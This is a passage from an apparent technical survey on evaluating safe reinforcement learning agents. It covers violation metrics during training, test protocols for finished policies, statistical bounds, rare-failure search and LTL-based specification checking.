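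These proofs cover problems with a finite number of states, so they give no guarantee for a robot with 62 continuous readings. But they do suggest plotting the running sum of positive parts against training steps. The curve should flatten as the agent learns. For run 1, it climbs for 2 million steps and then stays level. For the alternating agent, it keeps climbing at the same average slope, which shows that more training isn't reducing its violations.

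### Cumulative violation

CRAX includes a metric based on the positive part, scaled so that it is comparable across tasks. Tomilin and colleagues define the cumulative violation of a run as its average overshoot, expressed as a share of the budget. For a cost curve logged at $N$ evenly spaced points, this comes to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\Big\{\frac{\hat C_i}{d}-1,\ 0\Big\},$$

where $\hat C_i$ is the average episodic cost at point $i$. Run 1 exceeds the budget by 75 for a fifth of training, an average of 15 over the whole run, and dividing by 25 gives 0.6. In other words, its overshoot averaged 60% of the budget. Run 2 scores 0.

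Tomilin and colleagues computed cumulative violation for four constrained learners on the easiest level of each of the eight CRAX tasks, with ten seeds each. P3O had the highest on every task except the one where the robot circles a fixed point. PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier overshot less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either overshot, as its designers intended. All four learners overshot noticeably on the circling and block-pushing tasks.

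An agent can score zero on violations by hardly moving, as FOCOPS nearly did on the humanoid speed-limit task. Tomilin and colleagues therefore also report reward efficiency, the average reward over all of training as a share of the best final reward any constrained learner reached on that task. P3O had the highest mean reward efficiency, at 0.59, against 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for the PID variant. So P3O learned fastest, but it also violated the constraints most while learning. Reporting both measures shows this tradeoff, though whether it is a good one depends on how harmful a violation is.

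The formula averages over episodes before taking the positive part, so Policy A from the earlier comparison, which has a cost of 400 in 5% of episodes but only 20 on average, would add nothing to cumulative violation. Taking the positive part of each episode's excess before averaging would give an average excess of 18.75, or 0.75 of the budget. Coarser averaging can lower the score but never raise it, so an evaluator who has per-episode costs should use them.

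The value of $\hat C_i$ also depends on which episodes it includes. The definition by Tomilin and colleagues refers to "evaluated" episodic cost, which suggests separate evaluation episodes, but their list of experimental settings describes the reported costs as sums from the training rollouts, logged every million steps. The metric includes violations caused by exploration only under the second reading. Anyone who adopts the metric should say which kind of episode they used, and should use training episodes to support a claim about safety during training.

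### How often, for how long and by how much

Other metrics split violations into frequency, duration and size. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, introduce a Lagrangian learner that applies an extra correction whenever it is over budget, and they wanted to measure how well it recovers. They divide training into epochs, which are blocks of 20,000 steps, and average the episodic cost in each. If $\bar C_e$ is the average for epoch $e$, the violation frequency is

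$$\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{e\in W}\mathbf 1[\bar C_e>d],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the set of epochs after the first 30% of training. Their runs had 500 epochs, so $W$ contains the last 350. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within budget, averaged over all violations. A third metric, reward preservation, divides the return after the recovery by the return before it.

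Leaving out the first 30% of training makes sense for checking whether a learner is stable once it has roughly learned the task. But it makes the metric unsuitable as a record of harm, since early training is often the most dangerous part. Run 1 is at four times the budget for 2 million steps, yet its violation frequency is 0, the same as run 2's. Measured over the whole run, it would be 20%.

Violation frequency also doesn't account for the size of a violation, so an epoch with an average cost of 25.1 counts as much as one with an average of 200. This matters for learners whose cost settles at the budget, because an epoch contains only 20 episodes of 1,000 steps and its average is noisy. A learner with a true mean cost of exactly 25 would exceed the budget in about half of its epochs by chance, while one that settles at 20 would exceed it much less often. The metric therefore partly measures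 how much margin a method leaves below the budget.

Time to safety is an average over violations, so adding brief violations can lower it. Suppose one run has a single violation that lasts 30 epochs, giving it a time to safety of 30. A second run has the same violation and 29 others that last one epoch each. Its time to safety is $59/30$, or about 2, even though it has more violations. A violation that lasts until the end of training has no recovery time, so an evaluator has to decide how to count it.

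In the results of Belouadah and colleagues, recovery time and number of violations sometimes rank methods in opposite orders. On the goal task for the Point robot, CSPO did better than PPO-Lagrangian on both metrics, with an average recovery time of 3.1 epochs against 7.1 and 66 violations against 112. (The violation figures must be counts of epochs, because FOCOPS has 215 violations with an average recovery time of 21 epochs, and 215 separate violations of that length wouldn't fit into 500 epochs.) On the button task, CSPO again recovered faster, in 3.7 epochs against 5.1, but it was over budget in 104 epochs against 83. Reward preservation differed little between methods on the goal task, where all six learners scored between 0.98 and 1.00.

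Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the proportion of violations during training, their average magnitude, and the average cost in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. They adjust the Lagrange multiplier with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates disturbances to a system and cancels them. On a task where a car pushes a box, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier had a violation rate of 62% and an average magnitude of 12.4. The ADRC multiplier lowered the rate to 42%, but the magnitude only to 11.7.

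Interpreting a violation magnitude requires knowing whether it is averaged over all of training or only over the parts in violation. The published numbers are enough to work this out if the budget was the usual 25. DDPG, another learner in the comparison, had an average cost of 35.0 on the same task with an ordinary multiplier, which is 10 above the budget, and a violation rate of 65.5%. Its average excess while in violation must therefore have been at least $10/0.655\approx 15$. The reported magnitude is 12.5, so it must be an average over all of training, with the safe parts counted as zeros.

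Dividing magnitude by rate gives the typical excess during a violation, which is about 20 for the PID-controlled multiplier and 28 for the ADRC one. Violations therefore seem to be rarer but larger with ADRC, though results varied a lot between runs, so the increase in size may be noise. The calculation is still useful because a lower magnitude can come from fewer violations, smaller ones, or both.

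The metrics so far give the following results for the two invented runs:

| Metric | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Cost rate | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Signed violation | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Sum of positive parts | 150,000 | 0 |
| Average excess per episode | 15 | 0 |
| Cumulative violation | 0.6 | 0 |
| Violation frequency, whole run | 20% | 0% |
| Violation frequency, last 70% | 0% | 0% |

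If harm is proportional to the number of unsafe steps, the runs are equally harmful, and the cost rate correctly gives them the same score. If every policy used in training must stay within budget, only run 2 meets the requirement, and cumulative violation is the better metric. An evaluator should report both the cost rate and cumulative violation.

### Long unsafe stretches

None of these metrics reflects how long the unsafe stretches within an episode are. The severity measure that Eckel and colleagues propose for this purpose is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each episode $\tau$, let $m_\tau$ be the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and $\ell_\tau$ the length of the episode. A rollout $D$ is the batch of episodes that the learner collects between updates. Its score is the worst ratio in the batch, and EMCC is the average score over rollouts:

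$$\mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb E_{D}\Big[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{\ell_\tau}\Big].$$

Eckel and colleagues measure the longest unsafe stretch in each rollout as a fraction of the episode. For each third of training, they average this measure over only the worst 10% of rollouts, as in CVaR. A value of 0.5 means that the longest unsafe stretch in those rollouts lasted about half an episode on average.

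They tested five constrained learners with three seeds each. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO learn only from fresh experience. The other three build on SAC and reuse stored experience: SAC-Lagrangian, SAC-LB with its barrier function, and WCSAC, which constrains CVaR instead of the mean. On Safety-Gymnasium's circle task for the Point robot, the results were:

| Learner | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third |
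|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| CPO | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| SAC-LB | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| WCSAC | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

SAC-Lagrangian had the highest cost rate but the lowest EMCC in the last two thirds of training. A third of its training steps were unsafe, but late in training the unsafe steps came in relatively short stretches. Eckel and colleagues take this as evidence that cost rate alone is too simple a measure. All five learners had their highest EMCC in the first third of training, most of which would be excluded from Belouadah and colleagues' violation frequency.

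The comparison across all five learners is uneven, though. Each rollout is scored by its highest episode ratio, and on this task a rollout contained 20 episodes for TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO but one for the SAC-based learners. The maximum of 20 values tends to be higher than a single value. Suppose 5% of a policy's episodes have a ratio of 0.8 and the rest have 0.1. With one episode per rollout, half of the worst 10% of rollouts score 0.8 and half score 0.1, so EMCC is 0.45. With 20 episodes per rollout, about 64% of rollouts contain at least one 0.8 episode, so all of the worst 10% score 0.8 and EMCC is 0.8.

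Some of the findings hold despite this objection. Among the three SAC-based learners, which all had one episode per rollout, SAC-Lagrangian still has the highest cost rate and the lowest late EMCC. On the hardest level of Circle2D, a small test task that Eckel and colleagues built, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. CPO's EMCC was lower even though its rollouts there contained ten episodes and WCSAC's contained one, a difference that worked against CPO. An evaluator can remove the problem by grouping every learner's episodes into batches of the same size before taking the maximum.

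Splitting training into thirds also changes some conclusions. On the hopper's speed-limit task, SAC-LB did slightly better than TRPO-Lagrangian in the first third, with an EMCC of 0.76 against 0.85. TRPO-Lagrangian did better in the middle third, with 0.46 against 0.84, and in the last third, with 0.24 against 0.90. With three seeds, the small early difference is much weaker evidence than the large later ones.

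An agent can also have a low EMCC while exceeding the cost limit. In Circle2D, the agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden region, and episodes last at most 50 steps. On the three levels where the agent can enter the region, TRPO-Lagrangian went straight in despite the constraint. Its final policy had a cost of about 9 per episode against a limit of 5. Nine consecutive unsafe steps out of 50 give a ratio of only 0.18, and its EMCC in the last third was between 0.18 and 0.22, the lowest of the five learners on all three levels. Eckel and colleagues therefore read EMCC together with the cost curve. If EMCC is low and steady while cost stays above the limit, the agent has probably stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

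## Measuring the finished policy

To measure the finished policy, an evaluator stops the learning and runs new episodes. This is simpler than measuring during training, but small decisions about the test can change the result, and many tests are too short for the evaluator to learn much about rare violations.

### The test protocol

The evaluator starts by freezing everything that affects the agent's actions, which can include more than the neural network. The agents that Tomilin and colleagues trained on CRAX rescale their observations with a running mean and standard deviation. If these keep updating during the test, the agent's behaviour keeps changing too. Other agents run some of their computation only at test time. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces FOCAL, a learner that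 generates several candidate actions at each step, drops those that a second network rates as unsafe, and takes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. A test of FOCAL measures this whole procedure, so the number of candidates has to stay fixed as well.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy from some point in training. The evaluator should decide which one to test before seeing any test costs, and the usual choice is the last. If ten checkpoints each violate the constraint in 14% of episodes, each has about a 5% chance of completing 20 test episodes without a violation, and there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them does. An evaluator who tests all ten and reports the one with the fewest violations will therefore often report zero violations for a policy that is no safer than the others. If there is a good reason to choose among checkpoints, choosing with one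 set of episodes and testing with another avoids this problem.

Many agents explore by sampling each action from a probability distribution. At test time they can keep sampling or always take the mean. Training applied the constraint to sampled actions, so a test with mean actions measures a slightly different policy. That policy may well be safer, because random jitter near a hazard can push a robot into it, but a robot stuck inside a hazard might need some randomness to get out. Researchers should test the agent with the method it will use in deployment, and report which one that is. CRAX's final scores average 128 evaluation episodes, but as with its training curves, it is unclear whether those episodes are separate from training.

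Each test episode also needs a fresh layout. Safety Gym generates one automatically, but Ray and colleagues did not reserve any kinds of layout for testing, so a standard test uses new layouts of the same kinds as in training. Two policies being compared should be tested on the same layouts, so that neither gets easier ones by luck.

Finally, the evaluator reports cost beside return or success rate, because a policy can be very safe while doing nothing useful. CRAX includes a task in which the agent must walk with some feet off the ground. On the hardest version, five constrained learners had costs between 1.1 and 1.6, well under the budget of 25, but none earned a reward above 0.1. Plain PPO earned 15.6.

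### Putting costs on a common scale

A mean cost of 40 is a poor result on a task where plain PPO has a cost of 45, and a fairly good one where PPO has a cost of 460. To average over tasks, Ray and colleagues divide each policy's excess cost by PPO's:

$$\bar M=\frac{\max\{0,\ J_C-d\}}{\max\{\varepsilon,\ J_C^{\mathrm{PPO}}-d\}},$$

where $J_C$ is the mean undiscounted episodic cost and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the policy is within budget, and 1 means that it is as far over as PPO. CPO's average overshoot of 59% is a score on this measure. Because the numerator can't be negative, a very safe result on one task doesn't cancel an overshoot on another.

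The score depends heavily on how unsafe PPO is. On CRAX's easiest block-pushing task, PPO's cost was 227.7 and P3O's was 26.7, so P3O would score only 0.008 despite being over budget. The score also breaks down when PPO is already within budget, as it was on the easiest crouching task. The denominator there would be $10^{-6}$, so a policy with a cost of 26 would score a million.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler ratio. Their benchmark, DSRL, contains recorded runs from 38 tasks. Offline learners train on such recordings without acting in the environment, so they cause no violations while learning, and a test of the finished policy is the only direct measurement of their safety. The normalised cost is

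$$\frac{J_C+\epsilon}{d+\epsilon},$$

and a policy counts as safe if this is at most 1. The small constant $\epsilon$ only matters when the budget is zero, but there it matters a lot. With $d=0$, a mean cost of 1 becomes 11 if $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and 2 if $\epsilon$ is 1.

Liu and colleagues train each learner for three different budgets, with three seeds per budget and 20 test episodes per run, and average the ratios. Varying the budget is a good idea because a method might work only at the value its designers tuned it for. But averaging the ratios can hide failures. Ratios of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.5 average 0.9, which counts as safe even though the policy failed at one budget. Reporting each budget separately is more informative. Tomilin and colleagues did this when they trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Its cost followed the budget on every task, and tightening the budget from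 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it.

The same cancellation happens between tasks. In the comparison by Keswani and colleagues, a learner called LSPC had an average normalised cost of 0.32 over eight tasks from the Bullet-Safety-Gym benchmark, but its cost on one of them, a running task for a car, was more than twice the limit.

The ratio also depends on the budget. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, had a normalised cost of 0.33 on the car's easier goal task in the results of Liu and colleagues, and 1.54 in those of Keswani and colleagues, who set the budget to 10. Behaviour cloning ignores the budget, so the difference in budgets probably explains most of the change from a pass to a fail.

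Keswani and colleagues report that FOCAL satisfied the constraint on all 26 tasks, with three training runs of 20 episodes each. They note that the criterion concerns average episodic cost, so their results don't show that the agent is safe at every step, even though FOCAL's training uses step-by-step safety information. The averages also hide differences between runs. FOCAL passed the car's harder goal task with a mean normalised cost of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.10 over the three runs. Since cost can't be negative, three numbers can have this mean and spread only if two are close to 0 and the third is about 1.9. So one of the three policies had nearly twice the allowed cost.

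### A planner that became stricter at test time

An older experiment illustrates several of these choices. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to push a box to a goal. Their main network picks a point for the robot to head for, an optimiser plans a path to that point around the obstacles, and a separate controller steers the robot along the path. The optimiser multiplies any breach of its planning constraints, such as coming too close to an obstacle, by a penalty weight $\lambda$.

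During training, Yang and colleagues held $\lambda$ fixed to save computing time and encourage exploration, and the robots incurred some cost. At test time the optimiser increased $\lambda$ until it found an acceptable path. The mean cost was then 0.00 on four of the six combinations of robot and task, and at most 0.48 on the other two. The planner was stricter at test time, so the drop in cost is not evidence that the network had learned to be safer. The test figure is still a fair measurement of the whole system, provided that the system runs with the adjustable $\lambda$. Running it this way is slower, with each action taking 0.083 seconds on average to choose, compared with 0.00017 seconds for CPO and the Lagrangian learners.

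The test ran each policy from the last iteration for 50 episodes, using mean actions, and covered four seeds. With a cost budget of zero, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian pushed the box to the goal in at most 11% of episodes on any task, and most of their costs were still above zero. Yang and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A budget of zero is particularly awkward for a Lagrangian learner because the multiplier falls only when cost is below budget. Cost can't be negative, so the multiplier can only rise or stay the same.

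With a budget of zero, any cost is a violation, but Yang and colleagues mark a result as unsafe only if the cost exceeds 10. Their results also depend on when an episode ends. CPO's mean cost for the Point robot on the easier pushing task was 5.0 when they stopped each episode as soon as the box reached the goal, and 16.5 when the robot kept receiving new goals until step 1,000, so only the second result exceeds their threshold.

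### What a clean test proves

Suppose an evaluator runs $n$ episodes and none contains a violation. If the policy violates the constraint in a share $p$ of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance of such a clean test is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance is only 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Clean episodes | 95% upper bound on the violation probability |
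|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large $n$ the bound is about $3/n$, so showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes contain a violation takes about 3,000 clean ones. A single violation raises the bound to 22% for 20 episodes and 3.7% for 128. (These come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which works for any number of violations.)

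Yang and colleagues also moved their policies from simulation to a real robot arm and tested each on ten layouts. Both their system and TRPO-Lagrangian had zero cost. This is encouraging, but ten trials are too few to rule out that either one violates the constraint in a quarter of episodes. The success rates were much more informative, since their system pushed the box to the goal in eight of ten attempts and TRPO-Lagrangian in none.

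The bound applies to whichever event the evaluator counts. With a budget of 25, most episodes may contain an unsafe step, so it makes more sense to count episodes that go over budget. The unit has to be an episode because steps within an episode depend on each other. A test of 128 episodes with 1,000 steps each therefore counts as 128 trials, not 128,000.

Even a test with no violations gives little information about the worst episodes. If none of 100 episodes exceeds the cost budget of 25, the bound still allows 3% of episodes to exceed it. In an environment where an episode's cost can reach 1,000, the worst tenth of episodes could then average about 310, or 12 times the budget. The true average is probably much lower, but 100 episodes can't establish that without further assumptions about the costs.

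### One policy, or the method that trained it

Experimenters usually spread their test episodes over several seeds and pool the results, but pooling doesn't tighten the bound on any single policy's violation rate. Suppose three policies from three seeds each complete 20 episodes without a violation. Treating these as 60 episodes from one policy gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 4.9% on the violation rate. But if two of the policies never violate the constraint and the third does in 14% of its episodes, the chance of seeing no violations in all 60 episodes is $0.86^{20}$, or about 5%. The pooled test therefore can't rule out a 14% violation rate for any one of the three, which is the same bound its own 20 episodes give, so someone who intends to use a particular policy has to test that policy.

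Training with different seeds shows how reliably the training method produces safe policies, with each run counted as one trial. If three runs all pass, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a new run fails is 63%. If ten runs all pass, the bound is 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 passing runs. These bounds don't include uncertainty about whether each run really passed.

To measure how much seeds matter for average scores, Tomilin and colleagues trained eight learners with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of all eight CRAX tasks. They then calculated the 95% confidence interval around the mean final score for different numbers of seeds. Across learners, tasks, and both reward and cost, the interval's half-width averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. It shrank more slowly after that. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% of the mean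 on the goal and circling tasks but about 30% on the hardest, where some runs never learn a useful policy.

Few seeds can also make results look more certain than they are, so an evaluator who stops early because the interval looks narrow may be misled. On the reaching and block-pushing tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree.

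### Final policies on CRAX

The main CRAX comparison uses ten seeds, all eight tasks and all three levels of difficulty. Its learners include PPOCost, which subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, and CRPO, which takes a step to improve reward when it is within budget and a step to reduce cost otherwise. The percentages below are the share of tasks on which a learner's mean cost was under 25. A win is the highest reward among the safe learners on one task at one level, so there are 24 wins in total.

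| Learner | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Safe, average | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 25% | 12% | 0% | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | 88% | 38% | 25% | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 2 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 100% | 50% | 88% | 79% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | 38% | 25% | 12% | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 83% | 6 |
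| CRPO | 75% | 62% | 38% | 58% | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian passed the safety test most often but rarely had the best reward, while P3O had the best reward most often but failed the safety test on more than a quarter of the tasks. PPOCost did well at level 1, but its fixed penalty weight was too small for most of the harder tasks.

The percentages don't measure the size of a failure. At level 2, the PID variant was safe on 50% of tasks and PPOCost on 38%. The PID variant's four failures had costs between 25.2 and 26.5, while PPOCost's five ranged from 33.8 to 333. A tolerance of 1.5 units would have raised the PID variant to 100% and left PPOCost at 38%. On the easiest goal task, where ten seeds gave intervals of about 5%, the uncertainty in a cost near 25 is around one unit. Many of the results close to the limit could therefore change with new seeds.

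The costs of most of these learners stay fairly stable when the training settings change. Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings of several learners on three tasks, and on the goal and pushing tasks the costs of PPO-Lagrangian, the PID variant and FOCOPS nearly always stayed within about 1.5 of the budget. Rewards were much less stable. PPO limits how much it can change an action's probability, and lowering that limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, the PID variant and P3O on the pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81. All three then beat FOCOPS, which had beaten them before. So the "wins" column partly measures how well the default settings suit each learner.

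All of these agents observe a list of numbers, such as lidar readings and joint positions. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on 64 by 64 pixel images from a camera either on the robot or outside it. On five of the eight tasks, none of the four, including plain PPO, learned a useful policy from images. A low cost on those tasks would not be evidence for or against the safety methods, because the agents couldn't do the task.

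On the other three tasks (goal, pushing and circling), every learner earned less reward when learning from the robot's own camera than from the list of numbers, and less still when learning from the outside camera. With either camera, results varied more between seeds and the constrained learners no longer stayed within budget reliably, especially with the outside camera. Tomilin and colleagues describe safe learning from pixels as an open challenge.

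### Finding rare failures

Random testing becomes impractical when failures are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive at least that far to be reasonably confident that the car is good enough.

They found the same problem in simulation. They trained a humanoid for 300,000 episodes to stand without falling, and the finished agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the formula above, an evaluator would need about 330,000 random episodes, more than the whole of training, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

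Their solution uses the training log, because early versions of an agent fail much more often than the final one, and often in similar situations. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on the logged episodes to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To search for failures, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated the process. In the median case, this found a fall after 33 episodes instead of 110,000. In a driving simulator, where failure meant hitting a wall, it took 5 episodes instead of 1,000. To use this method, an evaluator has to log the starting conditions and costs of training episodes.

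A search like this shows that failures exist, but its failure rate says nothing about how common they are in ordinary use, because it deliberately picks bad cases. Importance sampling corrects for this. If $p(x)$ is the normal probability of starting condition $x$ and $q(x)$ is the probability with which the evaluator chooses it, the estimate is

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F_i,$$

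where $F_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1% of layouts are hard, the agent fails on 10% of those, and it never fails on the rest. The true failure rate is 0.1%, so 100 random episodes would probably show nothing. If the evaluator instead draws half of the test episodes from the hard layouts, about 5 in 100 fail. Each counts for $0.01/0.5=0.02$, which gives an estimate of $5\times0.02/100$, or 0.1%.

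Uesato and colleagues show that the best choice of $q$ is proportional to $p(x)$ times the square root of the failure probability. They don't know that probability, so they use the network's prediction. Prediction errors make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, as long as every starting condition that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected. The method works less well if the final agent fails in ways that earlier versions never did, because the training log then contains no examples of those failures.

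Later work protects against bad predictions by drawing some share $\varepsilon$ of the episodes from the normal distribution. No episode can then have a weight above $1/\varepsilon$, so one surprising failure can't dominate the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to derive a high-confidence bound on the failure probability. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply a similar mixture to robots that walk over varied terrain or handle objects while external forces push them. They point out that weights can grow very large when the evaluator chooses a disturbance at every step instead of once per episode, because the per-step weights multiply. A factor of 2 on each of 20 steps comes to about a million.

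*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) uses a generative model to produce new conditions instead of choosing among existing ones, and steers the model towards those with a high risk score. It addresses failures that need both an unusual situation and bad luck within it. If each has a probability of 1%, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and generating only the unusual situations raises it to 1 in 100.

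Statistical model checking approaches the problem from the side of guarantees. It estimates the probability that a run satisfies a stated property by sampling runs, and it fixes the number of runs in advance from the error and confidence that the evaluator wants. In the version that *RECREG* (2026) uses inside a shield, keeping the sampling error within $a$ with a confidence of $1-\delta$ takes

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2a^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

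runs. For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is about 18,400 runs. For a tenth of a percentage point it is 1.8 million, far more than the 3,000 clean episodes that would show a violation rate below 0.1%, because the formula has to work for any true probability. *RECREG* can afford many runs because it samples them from a learned model of the environment, which is much cheaper than running the agent. The result then also depends on how accurate the model is, and sampling more runs does nothing to reduce that error.

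Other work extends these guarantees. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025) cites a method for quantiles and CVaR, which would suit constraints on the worst episodes. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) uses sampled runs to compute upper and lower bounds on a policy's violation probability, then uses the gap between them to make the policy more robust.

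### Tests under shifted conditions

Every estimate so far applies to the conditions from which the evaluator drew the episodes. In the example above, hard layouts made up 1% of cases and the agent failed 0.1% of the time. If hard layouts make up 10% of cases where the agent is used, the same frozen policy fails 1% of the time. To redo this calculation for other mixtures, an evaluator needs separate failure rates for hard and easy layouts, not just the overall rate.

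The safety requirement can also change. Ray and colleagues proposed testing whether an agent adapts to new safety requirements on the same task, and whether it stays safe on a new task with the same requirements. Tomilin and colleagues ran the first kind of test. They trained plain PPO on the hardest level of several tasks for half of the steps, then used constrained learners to continue training from the resulting policy for the other half. On the reaching task, every constrained learner except FOCOPS ended up over budget, which suggests that behavior learned without a constraint can be hard to remove. On the walker's hazard path, starting from the PPO policy helped, because learners trained with the constraint from the beginning were overcautious and left much of the budget unused. This experiment measures adaptation, since the agents kept learning. To measure robustness, an evaluator would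 freeze a policy trained on one level and run it on the next.

Changes to the recorded data can also make offline learners perform worse. Liu and colleagues relabelled some dangerous runs as low-cost and highly rewarding to imitate faulty data. Several learners then did much worse in the test, and one of them, CPQ, had both lower reward and higher cost on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Removing some of the recorded data also raised the cost of most learners.

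Sensor errors are another common difference between simulation and use. Yang and colleagues' planner normally works from noisy estimates of obstacle positions. When they gave it the exact positions, one robot's reward on the pushing task rose from 4.3 to 10.0, while its cost was zero in both cases. The planner keeps a safety margin around obstacles, so here the noise reduced performance but not safety. A test that recorded only cost would have missed the drop in reward.

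He and colleagues tried to make robots more reliable on difficult terrain and under unexpected forces. They trained a specialist policy on situations with a high predicted risk. They also kept the original policy, because training on hard cases can damage ordinary performance, and for most of their robots a gate chose between the two. Failures in walking and handling objects fell by 59% to 67% compared with the original policies. In a small classification experiment, a network trained on many kinds of exception but few ordinary cases got 77% of unusual cases and 71% of ordinary cases right. A network trained on the opposite mix got 45% and 92%. An evaluator who tests a policy hardened in this way should therefore repeat the ordinary test too, with the same number of episodes as before.

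## Checking a written specification

A sum of costs can't express a rule about the order of events. For example, a delivery robot might be instructed to "never enter a hazard, and recharge after every delivery". An evaluator could charge a cost for each step in a hazard, but whether a delivery breaks the recharging rule depends on what the robot did before it or does afterwards. To measure how often a policy follows the whole instruction, the evaluator has to translate it into a formula, decide how to detect the events it mentions, and have a program check every episode.

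### From a sentence to a formula

The formula refers to atomic propositions, facts that are either true or false at each step. The delivery robot example uses three: *hazard* (the robot is inside a hazard), *deliver* (it completes a delivery on this step) and *recharge* (it is drawing power from the charger). A labelling function $L:S\to 2^{AP}$ takes a state and returns the set of propositions that are true in it, where $AP$ is the set of all propositions and $2^{AP}$ is the set of its subsets. Applying $L$ at each step turns an episode into a trace, a list with one set of propositions per step, most of them empty in this example.

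Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is the usual language for rules about traces. It adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- $X\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true at the next step.
- $F\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true now or at some later step.
- $G\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true now and at every later step.
- $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ means that $\varphi$ stays true until $\psi$ becomes true, and that $\psi$ does become true at some point.
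- $\varphi\,W\,\psi$ is the weak version, in which $\psi$ may never become true as long as $\varphi$ then stays true forever.

The most literal translation of the robot's instruction is

$$G\,\neg\textit{hazard}\ \wedge\ G(\textit{deliver}\rightarrow F\,\textit{recharge}).$$

This sets no deadline, so a robot that makes 50 deliveries and then recharges once has obeyed it. If the designer meant that the robot must recharge before its next delivery, the second half should be $G(\textit{deliver}\rightarrow X(\neg\textit{deliver}\;W\;\textit{recharge}))$. If the designer wanted a deadline of 30 steps, the second half should be $G(\textit{deliver}\rightarrow F^{\le 30}\textit{recharge})$. The English sentence is consistent with all three versions, and the same policy can have a different satisfaction rate under each.

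A formula can also differ from its intended meaning in ways that are easy to miss. One of the Seaquest rules in *RECREG* is that the submarine should surface only with a diver on board, and part of the formula reads

$$G\big((\textit{surface}\wedge X\neg\textit{surface})\rightarrow G(\textit{surface}\rightarrow\textit{diver})\big).$$

The game starts with the submarine at the surface, and the condition on the left delays the rule until the submarine first leaves the surface. But the inner $G$ also covers the step on which it leaves, so the formula, read literally, counts an empty submarine's first dive as a violation. Putting an $X$ in front of the inner $G$ would fix this. The program presumably checked the intended version, because even an unconstrained agent rarely violated the rule in the experiments. An evaluator can catch such mistakes by running the checker on a few short, made-up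 traces for which the correct result is obvious.

### An automaton worked by hand

The checker is usually a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one set of labels at a time and moves to a new state. For "never enter a hazard, and recharge before the next delivery", three states are enough:

| Current state | Reads *hazard* | Reads *deliver* | Reads *recharge* | Reads nothing |
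|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Violated | Owes a recharge | Ready | Ready |
| Owes a recharge | Violated | Violated | Ready | Owes a recharge |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

(If *hazard* is true together with another label, the hazard column applies. The table assumes that the robot can't deliver and recharge on the same step.)

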